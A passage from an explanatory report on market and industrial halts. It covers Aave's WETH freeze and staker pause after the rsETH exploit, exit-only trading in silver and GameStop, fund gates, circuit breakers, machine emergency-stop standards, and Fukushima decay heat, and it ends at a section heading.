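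A user on Aave's forum argued that reopening would speed up withdrawals and leave a larger loss for those who remained. He added that people with bots could watch the pool and withdraw any WETH that came in, while ordinary suppliers could not. He was right about who would get out first, but his argument about the size of the loss holds only when repayments fund the withdrawals. If a new supplier puts in 100 ether and an old one takes it out, the pool stays the same size and the newcomer takes over the old supplier's share of the loss. That is acceptable if the newcomer understands the risk, but some depositors won't.

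Another user defended the freeze as a way to stop suppliers from borrowing other tokens to exit their positions. This is a good reason to forbid borrowing against WETH, especially on Mantle, but not to refuse WETH deposits. On Ethereum, Aave accepted deposits while keeping the ban on borrowing against them.

When Aave lifted the freeze on WETH, it reopened both deposits and loans. The head of strategy at Spark, a rival lending protocol, complained that owners of other ether-based tokens could now borrow WETH cheaply for a nearly riskless profit. New deposits could go to these borrowers instead of to suppliers who were waiting to withdraw. Aave would have done better to accept WETH deposits but keep new loans closed until those suppliers had withdrawn. Version 4 of Aave has separate limits for supplying and borrowing each token, so its administrators could do this by setting only the borrowing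 limit to zero.

### Locking in the stakers

Aave has a loss-absorbing fund called Umbrella. Stakers deposit their claims on the WETH pool in the fund and earn extra interest, but they are the first to lose money if loans on the main Ethereum market go bad. To leave, they have to give 20 days' notice and then withdraw within two days. They can still lose their stake during the notice period, so they cannot escape a loss just by reacting faster than others.

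By 20 April, stakers had given notice to withdraw 18,922 of the 23,507 tokens staked in the fund. The fund was worth about $54 million, while WETH losses on the main market would be an estimated $92 million if Kelp spread the loss over all holders. Aave's incident report recommended pausing the fund, and Aave's *Pause stkwaWETH Umbrella Staked Token on Ethereum V3* put this to a vote.

The pause would have blocked both withdrawals and the automatic deduction of losses, but notice periods would have kept running. A staker whose two-day window opened and closed during the pause would have had to give another 20 days' notice. Aave's report pointed out that a pause of more than 22 days would cancel every existing notice and make the full fund available to cover losses. Aave presented this as a benefit, although RAAC's reviewers had treated a deadline that expires during a pause as a fault.

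A supporter of the pause said anyone could trigger the deduction once Aave's records showed a loss, while the value of rsETH was still uncertain. Stakers might then lose money to cover a gap that Kelp or others would later have filled. Stakers who objected said they had accepted an automatic rule and a 20-day exit, and Aave was changing both just as they began to matter. They also warned nobody would join the fund again.

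The risk of a premature deduction justified a delay, but not making stakers restart their notice. Aave could have suspended deductions and promised stakers who had given notice that they would keep their place in the queue. One staker proposed a similar limit, which would have stopped Aave from drawing on the fund more than 20 days after the theft.

It is unclear whether the pause took effect. Late in April, a user in Aave's forum thread wrote that it had not and was no longer necessary. LlamaRisk, a firm that advises Aave on risk, later wrote in Aave's *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* that the fund "had to be paused" and that this had required a full vote. LlamaRisk proposed letting the Guardian pause the fund directly. This would allow a faster response to an emergency, but stakers would no longer get a vote before Aave locked them in.

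### How the case ended

On 21 April, the Security Council of Arbitrum, one of the layer-2 networks, announced that it had frozen 30,766 ether held by the attacker. Aave calculated that returning this ether to rsETH's backing would cut the bad debt to $62.4 million or $162.5 million, depending on Kelp's decision. A group of crypto projects called DeFi United raised money to fill the gap. In *rsETH Incident Funding Update*, TokenLogic (2026) proposed that Aave's treasury contribute.

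The attacker's loans still could not be liquidated in the ordinary way because the price feed showed enough collateral, so on 6 May Aave liquidated them with code written for the purpose. According to Aave (2026), this and similar action at Compound recovered almost 107,000 rsETH, and DeFi United was to cover the remaining 5,200 or so. Crypto News Live's *How Aave Recovered From Its $293M Bridge Exploit in 40 Days* (2026) reported that rsETH was fully backed again by 26 May, so neither of the losses Aave had modelled occurred. A court dispute over the ether frozen on Arbitrum was still open at the end of May.

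Aave lifted the remaining WETH freezes in May. Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi Protocol Aave Reinstates WETH Borrowing Capacity Across Key Markets* (2026) reported on 17 May that people could borrow against WETH again on all six markets. Many users had left by then. According to Delphi Digital, the value held on Aave fell from $26 billion to $14 billion after the theft.

The user who could have sold his layer-2 claims at a loss of more than half had asked the forum whether to sell or wait. Another user told him to wait, which turned out to be good advice only because of a rescue that nobody had promised when he asked.

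## When a whole market may only exit, or may not exit at all

An entry halt on one account hardly moves the price, because everyone else can still buy what the halted trader sells. If an exchange applies the same halt to every account, the people who might have bought from her are no longer allowed to.

### Exit-only trading

In an ordinary market, a trader who is long futures can sell to a newcomer, who takes over the position. Under exit-only trading, the exchange bars newcomers, so she can sell only to someone who is short and wants to buy back at the same moment, and their trade cancels the contract.

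Suppose 1,000 contracts are outstanding in a metal, and traders may only close existing positions. Dealers who own the metal hold 700 of the short positions as a hedge, and speculators hold the other 300. Only these shorts can buy, so if the longs want to sell 400 contracts, at least 100 will stay unsold unless some dealers give up their hedges. The speculators also gain as the price falls, so they have a reason to wait. A low price can't bring in new buyers as it would in an ordinary market.

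The rule can also push a price up, because no new seller can step in when the shorts are desperate to buy back and the longs refuse to sell. Exit-only trading therefore hurts whichever side is more eager to leave.

### Silver in January 1980

By the end of 1979, members of the Hunt family of Texas and related companies held more than 195 million ounces of silver, about half of it through long futures contracts. According to the SEC's *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), silver cost less than $10 an ounce before August 1979, $34.45 at the end of the year and more than $50 at its peak on 17 January 1980.

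On 21 January the New York Commodity Exchange (Comex) limited silver futures to "trading-for-liquidation-only". Reason's *Money* reported the official explanation that large speculators were threatening a squeeze, in which short sellers cannot find enough silver to deliver. Others asked whether traders and companies that wanted cheaper silver had manipulated the price themselves.

Silver fell from about $44 to about $34 by the end of the month. Short sellers could still buy to close their positions, and the Hunts kept buying silver through contracts that had reached their delivery date. A blogger quoted in Financial Advisor's *Hunt's Death Revives Memory of Billions Lost on Silver Wager* therefore overstated the restriction by accusing the exchange of "basically outlawing the buying of silver".

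The order probably helped end the rise, but it is hard to say how much of the fall it caused. Silver was already below its peak by 21 January, and its average daily swing that month was 9 percent, compared with 1.2 percent the previous August. If 9 percent is treated as the daily volatility, a typical move over eight trading days is about 25 percent, slightly more than the 23 percent fall from $44 to $34.

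The crash came seven weeks after the order. Silver traded between $31 and $38.50 through February and early March, then fell from $29.75 to $10.80 in the 14 business days to 27 March. By then the main problem was debt. At the end of December, a $30,000 deposit was enough to control a contract for more than $170,000 of silver, and each $1 fall in the price cost the holder $5,000. The Hunts borrowed heavily to meet their brokers' demands for cash and stopped paying on 25 and 26 March.

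Silver has since crashed for reasons other than an exit-only order. In January 2026 it rose 60 percent to a record $118.45, then lost 31 percent by 2 February. S&P Global's *The rise and fall of the silver price* (2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from CME Group's margin increases.

For much of the 1980 crash, Comex also limited price falls to $1 a day on contracts for later months, while the spot price, for immediate delivery, fell freely. Nobody would buy the later contracts at their official prices, so brokers could sell them only near the much lower spot price. On 14 March, the limits hid a loss in the Hunts' accounts at the broker Bache, which appeared to be $130 million in credit at official prices but were $107 million in deficit at the spot price.

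The SEC staff found that Bache asked Comex not to open the silver market on 27 March, but Comex kept it open. Bache had reason to want a pause because silver reached its low that day, and anyone forced to sell got a very low price. But Bache was also paying the clearing houses $22.5 million a day for losses that the Hunts no longer covered, and a closed market would have left it holding the contracts. By the end of 28 March, Bache and four other brokers had sold almost all of the Hunts' net long futures.

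### GameStop in January 2021

GameStop is a chain of video game shops whose shares became popular on social media. The SEC's *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021* (2021), as quoted in Colligan Law's *S.E.C. Releases Meme Stock Report Examining 2021 Trading Frenzy*, put the rise in the share price at about 2,700 percent from its low on 8 January to its high on 28 January. The number of accounts trading the stock each day rose from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000.

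On 28 January several brokers stopped customers from buying GameStop. Robinhood, a trading app, made it "position closing only", which let customers sell the shares they had but not buy more. Robinhood needed to reduce the deposit it owed to its clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which required brokers to post cash in case they failed during the two days that share trades then took to settle. A customer's purchase could increase the deposit, and another customer's sale could offset that increase.

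A report by staff of the House Financial Services Committee reconstructs the morning, in Eastern time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 7:15 | The clearing house confirms that Robinhood must have about $3.7 billion on deposit |
| About 8:15 | It offers to cut one part, a charge for thinly capitalised brokers, from about $2.3 billion to $835 million. Robinhood says it has decided to restrict some stocks to closing trades |
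| 9:11 | It waives that charge completely, leaving a requirement of about $1.4 billion. Robinhood pays the missing $734 million |
| 9:30 | The market opens |

The Congressional Research Service's *GameStop-Related Market Volatility* describes the clearing house as reducing what Robinhood owed when the broker agreed to restrict trading in 13 stocks. The timing makes it less likely that this was a bargain, because Robinhood had decided on the restrictions before the waiver. The clearing house also waived the same charge for all six brokers that owed it, because it feared that collecting the money could endanger the wider market. If Robinhood had failed to pay, the clearing house could have taken over its portfolio and sold it.

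Closing-only trading was a sensible choice for Robinhood. A full halt would also have stopped new purchases, but it would have prevented customers from selling their holdings of a highly volatile stock, which were worth as much as $2.6 billion.

Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee wrote in a memo that the decision "created a market without buyers". That is an exaggeration, because customers of brokers without restrictions could still buy, but it would have been close to the truth if every broker had imposed them. Under a universal exit-only rule, the only purchases left would have been those by short sellers closing their positions, which SEC staff found were a small fraction of all buying, according to Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*.

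The committee concluded in its main report that the restrictions, together with outages at some brokers, put downward pressure on prices. The value of GameStop shares held by Robinhood customers fell from its $2.6 billion peak to $1.2 billion the day after the limits began, though that drop reflects both lower prices and customers' own sales. By the end of the first week of February, the stock had fallen more than 86 percent from its high. A price that has risen 28-fold in under three weeks can collapse without trading restrictions, so the limits may have affected the timing of GameStop's fall more than its size.

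### When people expect the exits to close

Exit-only trading lets holders sell but leaves them with too few buyers. If a rule can block exits, people who expect to be locked in try to leave before anyone applies it.

Cipriani, Martin, McCabe and Parigi set out this argument in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (2014), which they also summarised on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. A *gate* is a temporary ban on withdrawals from a fund. Their model works roughly as follows:

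1. A fund promises to repay investors on demand, but part of its money is in loans that it cannot sell quickly. Some investors learn that these loans may have gone bad and expect to know more soon.
2. If the fund has no gate, they can afford to wait. Should the news be bad, they can still ask for their money then.
3. If the fund has a gate, bad news is likely to close it before they get out.
4. They therefore withdraw now, while the loans may still turn out to be sound.

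Suppose an investor has $100 in the fund and earns 5 cents by staying another week. If bad news comes, she expects to lose 50 cents without a gate, because she may be slow to withdraw. With a gate, being locked in will cost her $4, because she has bills to pay. She therefore stays in a fund without a gate as long as the chance of bad news is below about 10 percent, but leaves a fund with one once the chance passes 1.25 percent. Her withdrawal also uses up some of the fund's cash, which gives the next investor more reason to leave.

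The four economists also showed that closing the gate may be best for a fund's own investors once the crisis has begun. This makes the problem hard to solve, because investors know that a fund that promises never to use its gate will be tempted to break the promise.

### Money market funds in March 2020

Money market funds make short-term loans, and investors treat shares in them almost like cash. Prime funds lend mostly to banks and companies. In 2014 the SEC allowed these funds to charge a withdrawal fee or temporarily suspend withdrawals (a "gate") when the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30 percent of the total. Funds had to publish that percentage every business day.

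When the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, investors withdrew about 30 percent of the money in institutional prime funds, roughly $100 billion, within two weeks, although no fund had closed its gate. Withdrawals were heavier at funds with fewer liquid assets, as the pre-emptive argument predicts, but nervous investors would have had reason to leave those funds first under any rules. Investors also left offshore dollar funds, according to New York Fed research reprinted by Crane Data, and European reforms had also introduced gates and fees.

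Gates cannot be the whole explanation, because prime funds also had a run in September 2008, before the 2014 rules existed. The evidence does show that the gates, which were meant to stop runs, failed to do so in 2020. That run ended only after the Treasury and the Federal Reserve stepped in.

In 2023 the SEC removed the gates. It had concluded that investors withdrew partly to avoid them, and that the 30 percent threshold had made fund managers reluctant to use the cash they kept for emergencies. A fund that is winding up may still suspend withdrawals. Prime funds for institutions now generally have to charge a fee on days when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of assets, so that investors who withdraw pay for the sales they force on the fund.

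Like a gate, a fee with a threshold can give investors a reason to leave early. Huang and Keister (2023), in *Preventing Runs with Redemption Fees*, found that investors may run to avoid a fee that starts when a fund's liquid assets get too low. The SEC's new fee depends on withdrawals instead, but an investor who expects them to pass 5 percent tomorrow still has some reason to leave today. New York Fed economists favour swing pricing, which reduces the gain from leaving early by adjusting the price investors receive to reflect the cost of their withdrawals.

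*Redemption fees and gates in the lab* (Kiss, Rosa García and Voellmy, 2025) tested gates and fees on participants who could withdraw early if they saw a restriction coming. In the journal version, gates did not make participants less likely to run. Fees helped, but only slightly and after some time.

### Stopping the whole stock market

A market-wide circuit breaker halts all trading. In the United States, all stock exchanges stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. If it reaches 20 percent, they close for the day.

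In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2017), Chen, Petukhov and Wang modelled what happens as prices approach such a limit. Their model has one stock and two groups of investors, who disagree about how fast the stock's dividend will grow. The more optimistic group borrows from the other to buy extra shares. If the price falls to a set level, the stock market closes for the rest of the period.

Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. If optimists with 80 percent of the wealth value it at $100 and pessimists value it at $90, it trades at $98. Optimists can carry debt safely because they can keep selling as the price drops. Once the market closes, they cannot sell, and a large fall in the stock's value could leave them owing more than they own. So they have to sell shares to repay their loans before the closure,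 and the pessimists must be willing to hold those shares. The price at closure is therefore $90, no matter how few pessimists there are.

This explains the paper's odd result that a circuit breaker increases volatility more when pessimists hold less of the wealth. If they held half, the price would start at $95 and could fall only $5.

The optimists see the closure coming and start selling early. Prices become more volatile near the limit, and the market is more likely to reach that level than it would be without the limit. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, had already argued that traders would bring their trades forward to beat a halt. The one benefit of the halt in the 2017 model is that very large price ranges within a day become less common.

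The model probably overstates the effect of a 15-minute halt, because its market, once halted, stays shut until the end. It also leaves out panic and missing information, which halts are supposed to address. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a collapsing stock market to a bank run, in which people sell because they fear that others will. A pause might break that cycle. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) accept in the final version of their paper that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

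They also tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the index got closer to a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so the better evidence for a magnet effect is that volatility rose faster near the limit.

China's experience in January 2016 seems to show that a nearby halt can hasten the fall that triggers it, but the evidence from its index futures is more mixed. That month, the regulator introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and a closure for the day after 7 percent. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the market fell 5 percent, halted, and reached the 7 percent limit seven minutes after reopening. On 7 January the whole session lasted half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that day. In *Intraday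 price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that sudden price jumps in Chinese index futures became more likely when a halt was close, but neither volatility nor the chance of a fall increased.

The main reply comes from the exchanges. US markets halted four times in March 2020, and *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices then became about as steady as on other days that spring, and the index never reached the 13 percent limit. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, so there was little time for a magnet effect in that morning's share trading.

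The working group consisted of exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms, so it was judging its own members' rule. It also could not observe what would have happened without the halts. Hui Chen, who co-developed the model, looked at the same days and saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working. He thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

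The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, challenged the magnet effect, finding that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. The disagreement may come partly from the data, since the Federation studied shares around four halts and Chen's team used seven years of futures prices, mostly from days without a halt. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the US rule permanent.

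### One firm's kill switch

These results depend on how many people a halt affects and whether they can see it coming.

| Halt | Who is affected | Known trigger? | Can others see it coming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Everyone in the market | Yes, a 7% fall | Yes, from the index |
| Fund gate under the 2014 rules | Everyone in the fund | Yes, liquid assets below 30% | Yes, from daily figures |
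| Robinhood's limits | Its customers in certain stocks | No | No |
| Kill switch pulled by a supervisor | One firm or program | No | No |

When a supervisor stops the program with 100 index futures, the halt has no noticeable effect on the market. Thousands of other traders can still buy, so she can still find buyers during an entry halt. A very large firm's halt can affect the market. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in some stocks, and anyone selling those stocks lost their biggest buyer when Knight's router stopped. A clearing firm that restricts all its traders to exits at once could have a similar effect in a small market.

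A manual switch also gives nobody a chance to exit early. The supervisor pulls it because of a fault she did not foresee, and nothing prompts the faulty program to sell faster beforehand. An automatic limit is easier to anticipate. A trader who knows that her account will lock completely at a loss of $500,000 may sell everything when her loss reaches $450,000. In a money market fund, early exits leave the remaining investors worse off, but here they reduce the firm's exposure, which is the purpose of the limit. If the lock blocks only new positions, she may instead make a last large bet before it takes effect.

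Other traders can exploit a limit only if they know about it. If they learn that a firm must sell when the index reaches 4,900, they can sell first and buy back from the firm at a lower price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found that a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price, but it is simpler for a single firm to keep its limit private.

A lending protocol cannot do that, because its rules and balances are public. In April 2026, Aave's suppliers could watch the pool empty as they raced to withdraw. If administrators can pause withdrawals, users will leave as soon as a pause looks likely, and the protocol may lose its cash before any pause.

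## Industrial emergency stops: removing power, keeping power and releasing people

In a factory, exposure is mostly energy stored in things like a turning wheel, a raised load or a tank of pressurized gas. That energy can still injure people after the motors lose power, so machine-safety standards cover both what an emergency stop must switch off and what it must leave working.

### Three categories of stop

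IEC 60204-1 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Clause 9.2.2 of its sixth edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), defines three categories of stop:

| Category | Motor power while the machine is stopping | Motor power afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | On, to bring the machine to a controlled stop | Off | Yes |
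| 2 | On, to bring the machine to a controlled stop | On | Only under a narrow exception |

That edition, with a 2021 amendment, was still current in a collection that IEC (2026) published in July. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, a page for comments on draft standards, lists a seventh edition in preparation. The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

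Removing power means removing whatever produces force or torque. Opening a clutch or electronically preventing the motor from turning can be enough, so the machine's sensors and displays can stay on.

Clause 9.2.3.4.2 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks. After a category 2 stop, the controller may be the only thing holding a motor still, so a controller fault could restart the motor.

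Machines that become more dangerous when they lose power are the exception. The designer may keep the motors powered after the stop, but the machine must monitor itself for movement. If it detects a failure, it must cut the power without creating a hazardous situation.

### A spindle that keeps turning

Suppose a lathe's spindle and the workpiece clamped in it have a moment of inertia J of 2 kg·m² and turn at 3,000 revolutions a minute, or ω = 314 radians a second. Their stored energy is

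½Jω² = ½ × 2 × 314² ≈ 99,000 joules

which is about the energy of a one-tonne car at 50 km/h. The time they take to stop is Jω divided by the braking torque. Friction in the bearings supplies 5 newton-metres, and the motor's drive can supply another 200.

| Stop | Time until the spindle is still |
|---|---|
| Category 0, friction only | 126 seconds |
| Category 0, with a separate 100 newton-metre mechanical brake | 6 seconds |
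| Category 1, drive brakes correctly | 3 seconds |
| Category 1, faulty drive accelerates the spindle for 4 seconds before a timer cuts its power | 286 seconds |

Immediately cutting the power leaves the spindle turning for more than two minutes because it also disables the strongest brake. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a manual for its motor drives, warns users to keep everyone out of the area while a machine coasts to a stop.

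A category 1 stop is much faster if the drive works. If the drive is faulty, the spindle could reach about 6,700 revolutions a minute, with five times its original energy, before the timer ends, though a real machine should have a separate speed limit. A forced close-out has the same weakness if it relies on a faulty position record.

The mechanical brake is a good compromise. Springs apply it and electrical power holds it off, so it works when the power is off. It takes three seconds longer than the drive to stop the machine, but it does not depend on the drive, much as an independent exit routine does not depend on the program that has failed.

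The timer must also suit the machine. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors brake for about a second before the controller removes their power. If the lathe had the same setting, its spindle would still be turning at about 2,000 revolutions a minute when braking ended and would coast for another 85 seconds.

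When a stop involves a raised load, the order of the steps matters more than their speed. Suppose a motor holds a heavy part in the air and its brake takes a tenth of a second to grip. If the stop cuts the motor's power as it applies the brake, the part can fall about 5 centimetres before the brake grips. Keeping the motor powered to hold the part until the brake has gripped prevents this fall.

### What the red button must leave working

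ISO 13850 sets out how an emergency stop should behave, whatever kind of energy drives the machine. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodic review since October 2025. It exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Under clause 4.1.1.2, the stop overrides every other function of the machine, but "without impairing other protective functions". ISO's examples of these functions are releasing trapped people and putting out fires. The protection for equipment that releases trapped people was already in the first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996). If a printing press has a control that separates its rollers to free a hand, the emergency stop must leave that control working.

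An emergency stop therefore halts all production but still allows a few actions that protect people. The designer can choose these actions in advance because separating two rollers does the same thing every time, whereas the effect of a sell order depends on what the trader holds.

Clause 4.1.1.4 forbids the stop from making other safety functions less effective, and ISO notes that magnetic chucks and brakes may have to stay on for this reason. A magnetic chuck holds a steel workpiece with a magnet, which on some machines needs electricity. If the stop cut that power while a grinding wheel was still turning, the wheel could throw the workpiece.

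Clause 4.1.1.5 requires the machine to stop without creating additional hazards and without anyone having to do anything more. Under clause 4.1.1.6, a person deciding whether to press the button should not have to consider what will happen as a result. Somebody who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has no time to wonder whether the chuck will let go. The button doesn't even carry a label, because, as IDEC's *ISO13850* explains, a worker might hesitate over words he cannot read. (IDEC makes emergency-stop switches.)

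Someone using a kill switch at a trading venue has more to think about than a machine operator pressing an emergency stop, such as the protective orders she may lose. ISO requires the machine's designer to deal with such consequences before anyone uses it.

Each button should normally stop the whole machine. Clause 4.1.2 allows a button to stop a smaller area when stopping all linked machinery could create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. For example, if a conveyor carries bread through an oven, stopping the conveyor could leave the bread inside to catch fire. When a plant is divided this way, pressing a button in one area must not increase the risk in another or prevent anyone from using the buttons there.

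### Reset and restart

Releasing the button must not start the machine. ISO requires the stop to remain in force until somebody resets it by hand, and a separate command must then start the machine. IEC's sixth edition adds that a stop can be reset only at the device that triggered it, and that the machine cannot restart until every device has been reset.

Suppose two workers at opposite ends of a conveyor each press an emergency stop button. One finds nothing wrong and releases hers, but the conveyor stays still because her colleague, whose arm is still in it, hasn't released his. CME's kill switch works the same way when people have applied kills at more than one level.

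Clause 4.1.4 of ISO 13850 requires the machine's instructions to direct people to look for the cause of the stop before they reset it. IDEC also sells switches that several workers can lock with their own padlocks, so nobody can release the button until all the workers are clear of the machine.

By contrast, CFE's kill switch can expire without anyone resetting it, and a firm that blocked itself may be able to lift the block and resume trading with a single order. A separate reset would take only a moment longer and would give the trader a chance to check that the faulty program is disconnected.

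The IEC applies the same principle to radio-controlled machines. If a machine loses contact for longer than a set time, it must stop automatically, though some machines may first have to move to a predetermined state. When contact returns, the machine must wait for somebody to start it. It must also wait when power returns after a cut if an unexpected restart could hurt someone.

### Freeing somebody from a robot

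If a robot arm has pinned a worker against a wall, stopping it leaves him pinned. Cutting the power can make this worse, because the brakes in the arm's joints then lock it in place.

ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, covers "Movement without drive power" in clause 5.8 and has a matching clause on the instruction handbook. The 2011 edition, which it replaced, required robots to have joints that people could move without drive power in an emergency. Where practical, one person should be able to move them, using controls that are easy to reach but hard to operate by accident. The standard from ISO (1992) already had a clause on "Provisions for emergency movement".

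Rescuers need a way to move the arm without its motors because the motors or their control software may have caused the accident. Knight's traders had a similar problem with their faulty router.

To free a trapped worker on many robots, a rescuer presses a button that releases the brakes and then pushes the arm away. This may work if the worker is pinned against a wall, but if he is underneath the arm, its weight may bring it down on him, so somebody has to support it first. Whether releasing the brakes reduces the danger depends on where he is, which the robot may not be able to detect.

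Keeping a safety gate locked while a machine coasts down protects people outside but traps anyone inside. Makers therefore offer locks with an escape release, a handle that opens the gate from the inside even when the power is off.

Some newer robots can be dangerous if they lose power suddenly. ISO's *Robotics*, a separate draft standard, covers self-balancing industrial robots, including those that walk on two or four legs. It defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A category 0 stop could make such a robot fall on the person the stop was meant to protect, so the robot may need to sit or kneel first.

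### Valves that fail in opposite directions

Stopping everything in place usually doesn't make a chemical plant or gas terminal safe. Gas already in a vessel stays under pressure, and a fire beneath the vessel will heat the gas and weaken the steel.

Engineers therefore choose a *fail position* for each valve, the position it takes when it loses its power supply. In a common design, compressed air holds the valve in its normal position against a spring. When an emergency shutdown releases the air, or the air supply fails, the spring pushes the valve to its fail position. The usual choices are:

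| Valve | Fail position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow to a vessel | Closed | Stops more gas or liquid from entering |
| Fuel to a heater | Closed | Stops adding heat |
| Cooling water | Open | Keeps removing heat |
| Depressurising valve | Open | Lets gas out to a flare, where it burns |

This is the clearest physical example of an entry halt, because losing power both blocks what would add to the danger and opens a valve that lets gas out. It is also partly a forced close-out, since the gas leaves without anyone deciding to release it.

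The usual target for depressurising comes from American Petroleum Institute (API) Standard 521, a guide to pressure relief. In a fire, the plant should bring a vessel down to half its design pressure within about 15 minutes. This target applies to vessels with walls at least about 25 millimetres thick. Vessels with thinner walls heat up faster, so they may need to lose pressure sooner.

Suppose a vessel is at its design pressure of 80 bar when the valve opens. It has to reach 40 bar in 15 minutes. As long as the pressure is high, gas escapes at a rate roughly proportional to the pressure, so

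p(t) ≈ 80 × ½^(t/15)

with t in minutes. The pressure is about 20 bar after half an hour and 10 bar after 45 minutes. (This ignores the heat that the fire adds and the cooling of the gas as it expands.) An engineer can choose the size of the valve opening to meet the target years before there is a fire.

A valve that springs open when its air supply fails also has drawbacks. A brief failure can send a vessel's whole contents to the flare, even though nothing else is wrong. If the air fails across the whole plant, every depressurising valve may open at once and release more gas than the flare can handle. Designers can build a larger flare, or give some valves their own reserve of air so that they open later. Trading firms that close out their positions at the same moment have a similar problem, but no one designs the market to absorb all their sales.

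### A train that keeps going

The traditional emergency handle in a passenger carriage applies the brakes wherever the train is, even in a tunnel, where a burning train should not stop. An *emergency-brake override* lets the driver postpone the stop until the train reaches a better place.

Suppose a train is travelling at 80 km/h, 2 kilometres from the end of a tunnel, when a passenger pulls the emergency handle because of a fire. If the train keeps going, its front can be outside in 90 seconds. If it stops immediately, passengers who walk to that exit at 1 metre per second need 33 minutes, possibly in smoke.

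Under the European Union's technical rules for passenger trains, the alarm's effect depends on where the train is. When a train is leaving a platform, the alarm applies the brakes directly, because somebody may be caught in a door. Elsewhere, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm. If the driver does not, the train brakes automatically, though the driver can still override this.

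This arrangement lets the driver use his judgement, but still stops the train if he has collapsed. A driver who is conscious but misjudges the emergency can carry a passenger further from help.

The override is useful only if a burning train can still move. The EU rules therefore also require trains to be able to keep running with a fire on board for 4 or 15 minutes, depending on the category of train. At 80 km/h, a train covers 20 kilometres in 15 minutes.

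### What software can copy

A software halt can stop a program from acting while leaving its monitoring on, as the machine standards allow for machines. A halted trading program should lose its ability to send orders but keep receiving reports of its trades, because whoever closes the position will need them. Software can also keep reset separate from restart with almost no extra work.

A spring is harder to copy in a market, where the closest equivalent is a stop order already waiting at the exchange, which can close a position after the firm's own systems have failed. CME's kill switch cancels such orders, which is like removing the springs from the depressurising valves during a shutdown. Unlike a spring, which always pushes the valve the same way, a stop order can open a new position instead of closing one if the firm has already sold its contracts.

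Physical energy also tends to dissipate. The spindle in the example is harmless after 126 seconds even if nobody intervenes, and the vessel loses half its remaining pressure every 15 minutes. A market position does not shrink with time, and the possible loss on it keeps growing until somebody closes it.

Gas also leaves an open valve without anyone's agreement, but a sale needs a buyer and a refund needs a payment company to process it. The buyer or payment company may refuse, ask for a better price or be closed for the day. Unlike gas, people may also react to the prospect of a halt, as investors did when they withdrew from money market funds partly to avoid being locked in.

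For this reason, the designer of a trading halt cannot fully meet ISO's requirement that people be able to press the button without considering the effects. A lathe maker can repeatedly time how long the spindle takes to stop before selling the machine. Staff at a trading firm can rehearse disconnecting a program, checking the position and sending the closing orders, but the firm can't find out in advance what buyers will pay.

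## Stops that removed the way to safety, and recovery actions that did harm

Engineers can test a stop only against the failures they have thought of. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, a flood cut the power to a circuit that detected broken pipes. The safety logic responded as it would to a broken pipe, by closing the valves of a cooling system that the reactor badly needed.

### Fukushima: heat after shutdown

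When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, control rods stopped the chain reaction in unit 1. The fuel still gave off *decay heat*, which comes from the radioactive remains of atoms that have already split. No switch can stop it. A standard approximation for decay heat, as a share of full power, is

0.066 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, puts unit 1's full heat output at 1,380 megawatts. For a reactor of that size that has run for a year, the formula gives:

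| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 88 megawatts |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 37 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 15 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 6.5 megawatts |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 3.5 megawatts |

The tsunami cut the plant's power about 50 minutes after the shutdown. By then the fuel was producing roughly 15 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about 35 tonnes of water an hour. Unless something condenses the steam or replaces the water, the fuel eventually becomes uncovered and melts.

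Unit 1 had two isolation condensers for this purpose. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of cold water, condensed, and ran back by gravity, so the system needed no pump. The tanks held enough water for about eight hours of cooling. Each condenser had four valves, two inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) and two outside. Operators started and stopped the cooling with one of the outer valves. They had last closed it at 15:34, about three minutes before the power failed, and reopening it should have been enough to restart the cooling.

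### Why the valves closed

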